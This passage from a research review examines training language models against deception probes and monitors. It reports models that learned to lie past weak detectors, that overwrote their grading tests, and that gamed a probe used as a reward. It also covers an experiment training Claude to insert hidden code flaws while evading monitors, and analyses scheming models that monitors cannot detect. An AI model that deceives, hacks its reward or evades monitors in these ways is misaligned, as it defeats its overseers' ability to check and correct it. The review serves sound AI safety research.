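Training more than doubled the share of deceptive replies and widened the gap between the judges. A person labelled the 33 replies from the final model on which the judges disagreed, and sided with the stricter judge on 28. The trained model had learned to play down problems or change the subject, which the judge with simpler instructions often missed. Relying on that judge alone would have led researchers to underestimate the increase in deception.

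The researchers also checked whether training had hidden the models' lies by changing their activations. They trained new probes on the activations of the trained 8B and 70B models, and the rate of undetected lies hardly changed. This suggests the original probes had not missed lies simply because they read the original model's activations. However, the new probes used the same kind of training data and may have missed the same kinds of lies.

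The results only partly satisfy the test for persistence. No probe affected the models while they answered the test questions, so their honesty didn't depend on an active probe. But the probe had also operated out of the models' view during labelling, and nothing in the prompts distinguished training from testing. The studies don't show how a model would behave if it could tell that nobody was checking, or whether its honesty would survive further training for other goals.

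Lies are also unusually easy to catch in DolusChat because the background information always shows whether a reply is true. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* acknowledges in its summary that a monitor reading the text would outperform the probe. Neither study tested lies about facts that exist only inside the model.

### Scores as penalties and rewards

Other researchers have used monitors more directly, to change the reward during training. *Steering RL Training* (2025), a forum post on a project by Aria Wong, compares ways to prevent reward hacking. In the coding task, which *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions* also describes, a 4B Qwen3 model can overwrite the tests that grade its code. Reward hacking differs from lying, but in both cases a penalty may either remove the behaviour or hide it.

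The post includes models trained with the loophole and no protection and, as a baseline, models trained on a version of the task without the loophole. An intervention works if the model hacks no more often than the baseline models. This test checks behaviour directly and doesn't depend on the monitor used in training.

Training on a probe with about 80% accuracy reportedly removed the reward hacking, but this is unconfirmed. It is plausible for a coding task, because the model can earn the reward honestly by writing working code. The accuracy alone wouldn't explain it, since 80% could mean that the probe misses many hacks or that it flags many honest solutions.

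The post also reports that some models learned to exploit flaws in the monitors. It stresses that researchers need several training runs to judge an intervention, so a single success could be luck. On Wong's funding page for the project, *Mitigating Reward Hacking Through RL Training Interventions*, another user of the code commented that it replicates. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* uses the same 4B model in coding, medical chat and biography writing, so it covers more tasks but no other model sizes.

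The clearest example of an accurate probe that failed as a reward comes from *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier* (Yeung and Ramaswamy, 2026), a student report for a Stanford course. Yeung and Ramaswamy trained a 0.5B Qwen2.5 model on an arithmetic game in which it must combine given numbers to reach a target. A linear probe on the model's activations at the end of its reasoning predicted whether the answer would be correct, with an AUROC of 0.982.

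The probe raised accuracy from 54.9% to 67.0% when it was used only to choose the best of 16 attempts. Using the same probe as the reward in reinforcement learning lowered accuracy by 25 percentage points, or by 22 points when training began from an earlier version of the model. According to Yeung and Ramaswamy, the model had learned to produce features of style and structure that were correlated with correct answers in the probe's training data, without getting the answers right.

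They also tested whether pushing activations along the probe's direction affected accuracy. Before the probe training, on 97 partial solutions, this gave accuracy seven percentage points lower than pushing along a random direction, apparently by chance. After the training, it gave accuracy eight points higher than a random direction did, so they argue that training had made the model partly rely on the probe's direction. This is weak evidence, because the earlier difference was nearly as large.

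The project deserves less weight than the two larger studies. It is coursework, its probe detects correctness instead of deception, and the students ran the reward experiment on only one very small model, not on their 1.5B model. But arithmetic answers can be checked exactly, and training doesn't affect that check, so the drop in accuracy is unlikely to be a measurement problem.

Multiplying the probe's score by the result of the exact check prevented the collapse. A wrong answer could then receive at most a tenth of the full reward, however high its probe score. Accuracy rose by 2.8 points, which wasn't statistically significant. This method is hard to apply to deception, because a developer with an exact check for lies would have little need for a probe.

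## Using probes for both training and monitoring, now and with more capable models

A developer can use some probes to supply a training signal and others to check the finished model. This works only if the monitoring probes still detect the misbehaviour that the training probes miss.

### Toxic replies from a small model

Wehner and Fritz tried three ways to keep a working detector while training a model to be less toxic. They trained on an ensemble of ten probes instead of one, held two probes out of training, and trained two new probes on the finished model's activations. They used the base version of Gemma 3 1B because the chat version rarely writes toxic replies. The model responded to toxic comments from Civil Comments, a large collection of online comments, and a text classifier labelled each reply as toxic or not. They trained each probe on 500 labelled replies.

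In one experiment, the researchers used direct preference optimisation. The model wrote five replies to each of 10,000 comments, and the researchers labelled the reply with the lowest probe score as preferred and the one with the highest as rejected. For comparison, they also used the text classifier to choose pairs. In the other experiment, they fine-tuned the model on toxic comments and added the probe's score to the loss, backpropagating through the probe. The original model gave toxic replies 22–23% of the time.

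| Training | Toxic replies | AUROC, training probes | AUROC, held-out probes | AUROC, new probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference pairs, text classifier | 11% | – | 0.866 | 0.770 |
| Preference pairs, one probe | 14% | 0.977 | 0.938 | 0.926 |
| Preference pairs, ten probes | 15% | 0.987 | 0.994 | 0.992 |
| Toxic comments, no probe | 38% | 0.974 | 0.957 | 0.958 |
| Toxic comments, one probe in the loss | 35% | 0.942 | 0.947 | 0.973 |
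| Toxic comments, ten probes in the loss | 35% | 0.958 | 0.943 | 0.957 |

Wehner and Fritz conclude that retraining probes recovers high accuracy and so makes ensembles largely unnecessary, but in their experiments there was little accuracy to recover. The probes used in training never scored below 0.942, and new probes clearly beat them only after training with one probe in the loss. New probes did worst, at 0.770, after training on pairs chosen by a text classifier. Training with ten probes reduced toxicity no more than training with one, although in the preference experiment it was associated with a higher held-out AUROC.

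These differences may also be noise, because the researchers ran each condition once and measured toxicity on 100 prompts. If the AUROCs come from the same 100 replies, each one in the first three rows depends on only 11 to 15 toxic replies.

The most surprising result is that probes stayed more accurate after training when a probe chose the preference pairs than when a text classifier did. Wehner and Fritz suggest that the model keeps the features the probe uses because it needs them to tell preferred replies from rejected ones. However, in both cases the model learns only from pairs of texts and never receives the probe's scores, so this explanation needs to be tested separately.

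Wehner and Fritz also think that training with a probe in the loss lowered the scores of both toxic and harmless replies but mostly preserved their ranking. If so, a developer who kept the old threshold would miss many toxic replies.

### Where the labels for a new deception probe would come from

Retraining a toxicity probe is easy because a text classifier can label the trained model's replies. No such classifier exists for lies about what a model believes or wants. A developer would have to retrain a deception probe on a stand-in, such as prompted lies or false statements, and hope that it also detects lies about the model's beliefs or wants.

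*The Obfuscation Atlas*, a FAR.AI study by Taufeeque and colleagues, shows how this can fail. The researchers used reinforcement learning to train models on coding tasks that they could pass by hardcoding, which means writing the expected test answer into the program. According to a literature review posted on LessWrong in July 2026, the AUROC of general deception probes fell from about 0.99 to between 0.38 and 0.66. The lower range includes probes trained after the reinforcement learning. A new probe trained on labelled examples of hardcoding reached 1.00.

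So the information was still there, but finding it took labels for the exact behaviour, which a developer has only if they already know what the model is doing wrong. The share of responses calling hardcoding acceptable had also risen from 10–40% to 45–65%, so the general probes may have stopped firing partly because the models no longer represented hardcoding as dishonest.

Anthropic has studied methods for finding the truth direction with probes when the target data has no reliable labels. One method combines labels from an easy dataset with an unsupervised objective on the target data, and another combines the scores of several probes. The researchers then added irrelevant features, including sycophancy, punctuation and verb tense, to a set of maths problems. The most prominent of these features made the probes less accurate, and combining probes helped only occasionally.

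Good results on toxicity are weak evidence that probes would still detect a lie after the same training. *Cross-Dataset Transfer Evaluation of Deception Probes* found that probes transfer poorly between deception datasets, which is another reason for doubt. A developer could at least put a model organism with a known lie through the training, then check whether the old and new probes still detect that lie.

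### Rewards for correcting false claims

In their hallucination study, Prasad and colleagues used probes for both training and monitoring in a larger model, Gemma 3 12B. For monitoring, one probe locates factual claims in the model's long answers, and a second estimates whether each claim is false. When the second probe flags a claim, the model chooses in a separate context whether to keep, correct or withdraw it. Two more probes score the corrections and withdrawals, and training uses those scores in the reward. The researchers trained all four probes on labels from Gemini 2.5 Pro, which could search the web to check claims.

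The reward probes read a frozen copy of the original Gemma, so the trained model could fool them only through its text.

Prasad and colleagues report 58% fewer hallucinations, but that figure describes the trained model together with its probes. It also depends on sampling 32 candidate responses to each flagged claim and using the probes to choose one. The reduction has three sources:

| Source of the reduction | Contribution |
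|---|---|
| The trained model hallucinates less without any help | 10 points |
| Inserting corrections makes the model more careful in the rest of the answer | 35 points |
| Corrections and withdrawals resolve false claims | 13 points |

Only the 10 points measure a change in the model's behavior when no probe is running. The original Gemma, with the same monitoring and inserted corrections, achieved a reduction of roughly 31% without training. The trained model made 63.4 checkable claims per answer, compared with 63.6 before training, so it didn't improve by becoming vaguer. Its scores on standard benchmarks also hardly changed.

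The probes still worked after training. The monitoring probes, which played no part in the reward, caught 56–61% of false claims in the trained model's answers, and 85–88% of the claims they flagged were false. Prasad and colleagues tested the reward probes by using them to choose among 32 candidate responses. The chosen responses succeeded about equally often whether the probes used the trained model's activations or the frozen copy's. This check used one training run, but it suggests that training hadn't changed the activations in a way that made the probes stop working.

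It is weaker evidence that the model hadn't learned to fool the probes through its text. Gemini judged the final answers with the same prompts and tools that produced the probes' training labels. If Gemini mistook a false claim for a true one, the probes could learn that mistake and the evaluation would repeat it. The researchers audited some results by hand, which reduces this concern.

Hallucination is also a favourable case for training on probes. A model that doesn't know a fact can say so and still earn a good reward, and web search can settle most disputes about whether a claim is true. A model hiding its aims has no equally easy alternative if the rest of its training favours hiding them.

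### Kokotajlo's limit

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, has proposed a rule that would permit this kind of training as long as developers keep some test of what the model is really thinking and never train on that test or on "anything remotely similar to it". Yudelson (2026) quotes the rule in *Held-out Monitors Sometimes Degrade, Even When Not Trained Against* and strongly agrees with it.

The July 2026 review also adopts Kokotajlo's rule as its limit on what to train on. The rule excludes no training signal in advance, whether from outputs, written reasoning or activations, as long as measures uncorrelated with that signal remain for checking. On this view, probes have an advantage over monitors of written reasoning, because researchers can hold out probes trained on different data or layers and retrain them later. If training pushes a computation out of the written reasoning, a monitor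 that reads only that reasoning can't find it.

How much the rule forbids depends on which probes count as similar. Two probes trained on different examples of the same kind of lie may be too similar, because neither was trained on other kinds. They may also share labeling errors, or use a layer where some lies and honest answers have similar activations. Keeping one of them out of the model's training doesn't give it information that the other lacks.

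### Measuring shared blind spots

Wehner and Fritz found an average cosine similarity of 0.25 between the weights of their ten probes, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means directions at right angles. They took this as a sign that the probes would fail in different ways.

But probes with quite different weights can give nearly identical scores. The correlation between two probes' scores also depends on Σ, the covariance matrix, which records how the activations vary together:

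score correlation = *w*₁ᵀ Σ *w*₂ / √(*w*₁ᵀ Σ *w*₁ × *w*₂ᵀ Σ *w*₂)

Suppose the activations vary independently along two directions, with a variance of 100 along the first and 1 along the second. Probes with weights (0.79, 0.61) and (0.79, −0.61) have a cosine similarity of only 0.25, but their scores have a correlation of 0.99 because the probes differ only in their weight on the low-variance direction.

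A more direct method is to count the lies that both probes miss. If each misses a share *m* of all lies, and *φ* is the correlation between their misses, then

share of the first probe's misses that the second catches = (1 − *m*) × (1 − *φ*)

If each probe misses 10% of lies (*m* = 10%), the second probe catches 90% of the first one's misses when their errors are independent, 72% when the errors have a correlation of 0.2, and 45% when the correlation is 0.5. Its overall detection rate is 90% in all three cases. Training against the first probe removes the lies it catches and leaves the ones it misses, so the second probe's usefulness as a monitor depends on how many of those misses it catches.

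The calculation needs labelled lies, and training may change the correlation. Yudelson, of the research organisation Aether, therefore measured dependence differently, by testing whether training against one monitor makes another worse. The experiments used Qwen3-8B on coding tasks that it could pass by hardcoding. Each main run penalised the model for looking suspicious to one monitor and left the others out of training. The monitor was either a probe or a language model that read either its code alone or its code and reasoning. The probes again read a frozen copy of the model.

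Yudelson separates evasion, where hacks get lower suspicion scores than before, from degradation, where a monitor gets worse at telling hacks from honest code. The measure of degradation is

*d*′ = (average score of hacks − average score of honest code) / standard deviation

Training against a probe degraded all the language-model monitors, perhaps more than it degraded the other probe. Training against the weaker language model seemed to degrade the probes too. The stronger language model was very hard to evade, and training against it made most other monitors better at detecting hacks. A monitor's average score on hacks was more likely to fall than its ability to separate hacks from honest code, so setting a new threshold after training might make some held-out monitors useful again.

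Training can damage a monitor it never uses, as happened in one run. A model trained against the weaker language model monitor learned to write hundreds of times that its code was perfect, whether the code was honest or a hack. A stronger monitor that also read the model's reasoning began rating honest code as suspicious, and its AUROC fell from 0.996 to 0.810. The probes could no longer distinguish honest code from hacks at all.

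Yudelson tested one model in one environment, over a few dozen runs with wide error bars, so the individual correlations could easily change. Still, the results show that developers can't assume a monitor is independent just because it works differently from the one used in training.

### Choosing what to hold out

Using several different monitors in training can make evasion harder. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* describes an Anthropic experiment that trained Claude Sonnet 3.7 to insert hidden security flaws in code while evading monitors. When only its output was monitored, the model used its reasoning to design subtler flaws. When only its reasoning was monitored, it wrote reasoning that persuaded the monitor the flaw was harmless. With both monitors in training, it couldn't use its reasoning to get more flaws past them. But using more monitors in training leaves fewer for checking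 the trained model.

Researchers also disagree about which signals to keep out of training. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* suggests that developers might train on signals close to the computation, such as probe scores, and evaluate with measures of longer-term behaviour. Schoen's objection, covered earlier, favours reserving probes for evaluation, because a model's internals are the last place left to look. The Qwen3 results don't settle this, since training on probes also damaged language-model monitors, and vice versa.

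Probe design also matters. Wehner and Fritz cite work by Gupta and Jenner in which models learned to evade standard linear probes, while probes that pick out the most important tokens were harder to evade. A developer would want the more robust design for both training and monitoring, but using it for both would bring back the problem of the two probes being too similar.

*When should we train against a scheming monitor?*, a forum post, gives a way to calculate how much good the training has to do. Suppose that of 100 models a developer might end up with, 60 are aligned, 20 scheme in ways the monitor can detect, and 20 scheme undetectably. If training removes the detectable schemers and favours neither of the other groups, the share of undetectable schemers rises from 20% to 25%. Let *a* be the aligned share, *w* the share of detectable schemers, and *R* the factor by which training raises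 the ratio of aligned models to undetectable schemers. The share of undetectable schemers stays level or falls only if

*R* ≥ 1 + *w* / *a*

Here *R* must be at least 1.33. The post suggests estimating *R* by training against some uncorrelated monitors and testing with others, but says the result might not carry over to new situations. A commenter doubts that researchers could find enough uncorrelated monitors today, and recommends keeping all monitors as far from training as possible.

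### Training on probes now or later

"Now or later" can refer to stages of one model's training or to successive generations of models. Within one model's training, developers could use probes early, while the model can still develop good motives, or wait until after capability training. *Don't you mean "the most conditionally forbidden technique?"* recommends waiting. A commenter on *The Future of Aligning Deep Learning systems* also suggests late use, because a held-out tool eventually stops revealing anything new and developers might as well train on it then. These are conjectures, and no experiment has compared the schedules. The hardcoding study suggests that starting early is risky, because ordinary reinforcement learning shifted the models' representations even without a probe in the reward.

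One reason to start using probes for both training and monitoring now, with current models, is that researchers can still catch many mistakes by other means. *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026), from the evaluation organisation METR, compared models by the length of task they can complete. Models that could handle longer tasks were better at secretly completing side tasks, but also better at monitoring other models. The monitors in this work were language models, not probes, and the results don't show that overseers will fall behind the models they oversee.

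It is plausible that weaker models have fewer ways to evade a probe when evasion takes planning, but the claim is much less convincing when models can learn evasion by chance during training. In the preference experiments, some 8B models learned to tell lies that a weak detector missed, and a 0.5B model learned to get good probe scores without solving its arithmetic problems. No experiment has compared how easily models of different sizes evade equally good probes when an honest alternative is available.

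Developers who wait for larger models may get better probes, but the evidence that probes improve with scale covers only lies that models were prompted to tell. Larger models may also depend more on the features that probes read, though this is still mostly conjecture. Undetected lies in preference training decline as model size increases, but that doesn't settle the question.

In the example of 100 models, suppose a better probe could detect 36 of the 40 schemers instead of 20. Training that only removed the detected schemers would then leave undetectable schemers as about 6% of the remaining models, instead of 25%. But a probe kept out of training would also be more valuable, and *R* would have to reach 1.6 for training to avoid making undetectable scheming more common. Higher accuracy alone therefore doesn't make it safe to use every good probe in training. Developers also need a second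 good probe, or another kind of test, whose errors differ from those of the first.

Neither choice is easy to reverse. Goodfire has already announced a private beta of Silico, a platform for training language models, and used it to reproduce its hallucination method. Companies that build their training around such tools may keep using them on models for which nobody has checked the held-out monitors. The commenter on *When should we train against a scheming monitor?* adds that companies have an incentive to claim success, and that outsiders will struggle to prove them wrong once training has made the most obvious measure unreliable. But if researchers wait instead of testing these methods on weaker models, they may have to learn how the methods fail on stronger ones. Experiments on models that nobody plans to deploy avoid much of this trade-off.

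A model that reasons about its probe could try to evade it deliberately. In the discussion of *The Future of Aligning Deep Learning systems*, a commenter argues that a person with a lie detector in their brain could try out different thoughts until it stopped reacting. The post's author replies that standard reinforcement learning computes the reward after the model has finished thinking, so the model gets no such feedback as it works. That makes deliberate trial and error harder, but it wouldn't stop a model that had learned how probes work from published research or that remembered earlier attempts.

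Such a model might try to evade probes in general, including ones it had never trained against. Holding out a probe from training protects against evasion that training produces by accident, but may do little against deliberate evasion of all probes. None of the training experiments described here tested a model of any size that knew about its probe and was trying to defeat it.
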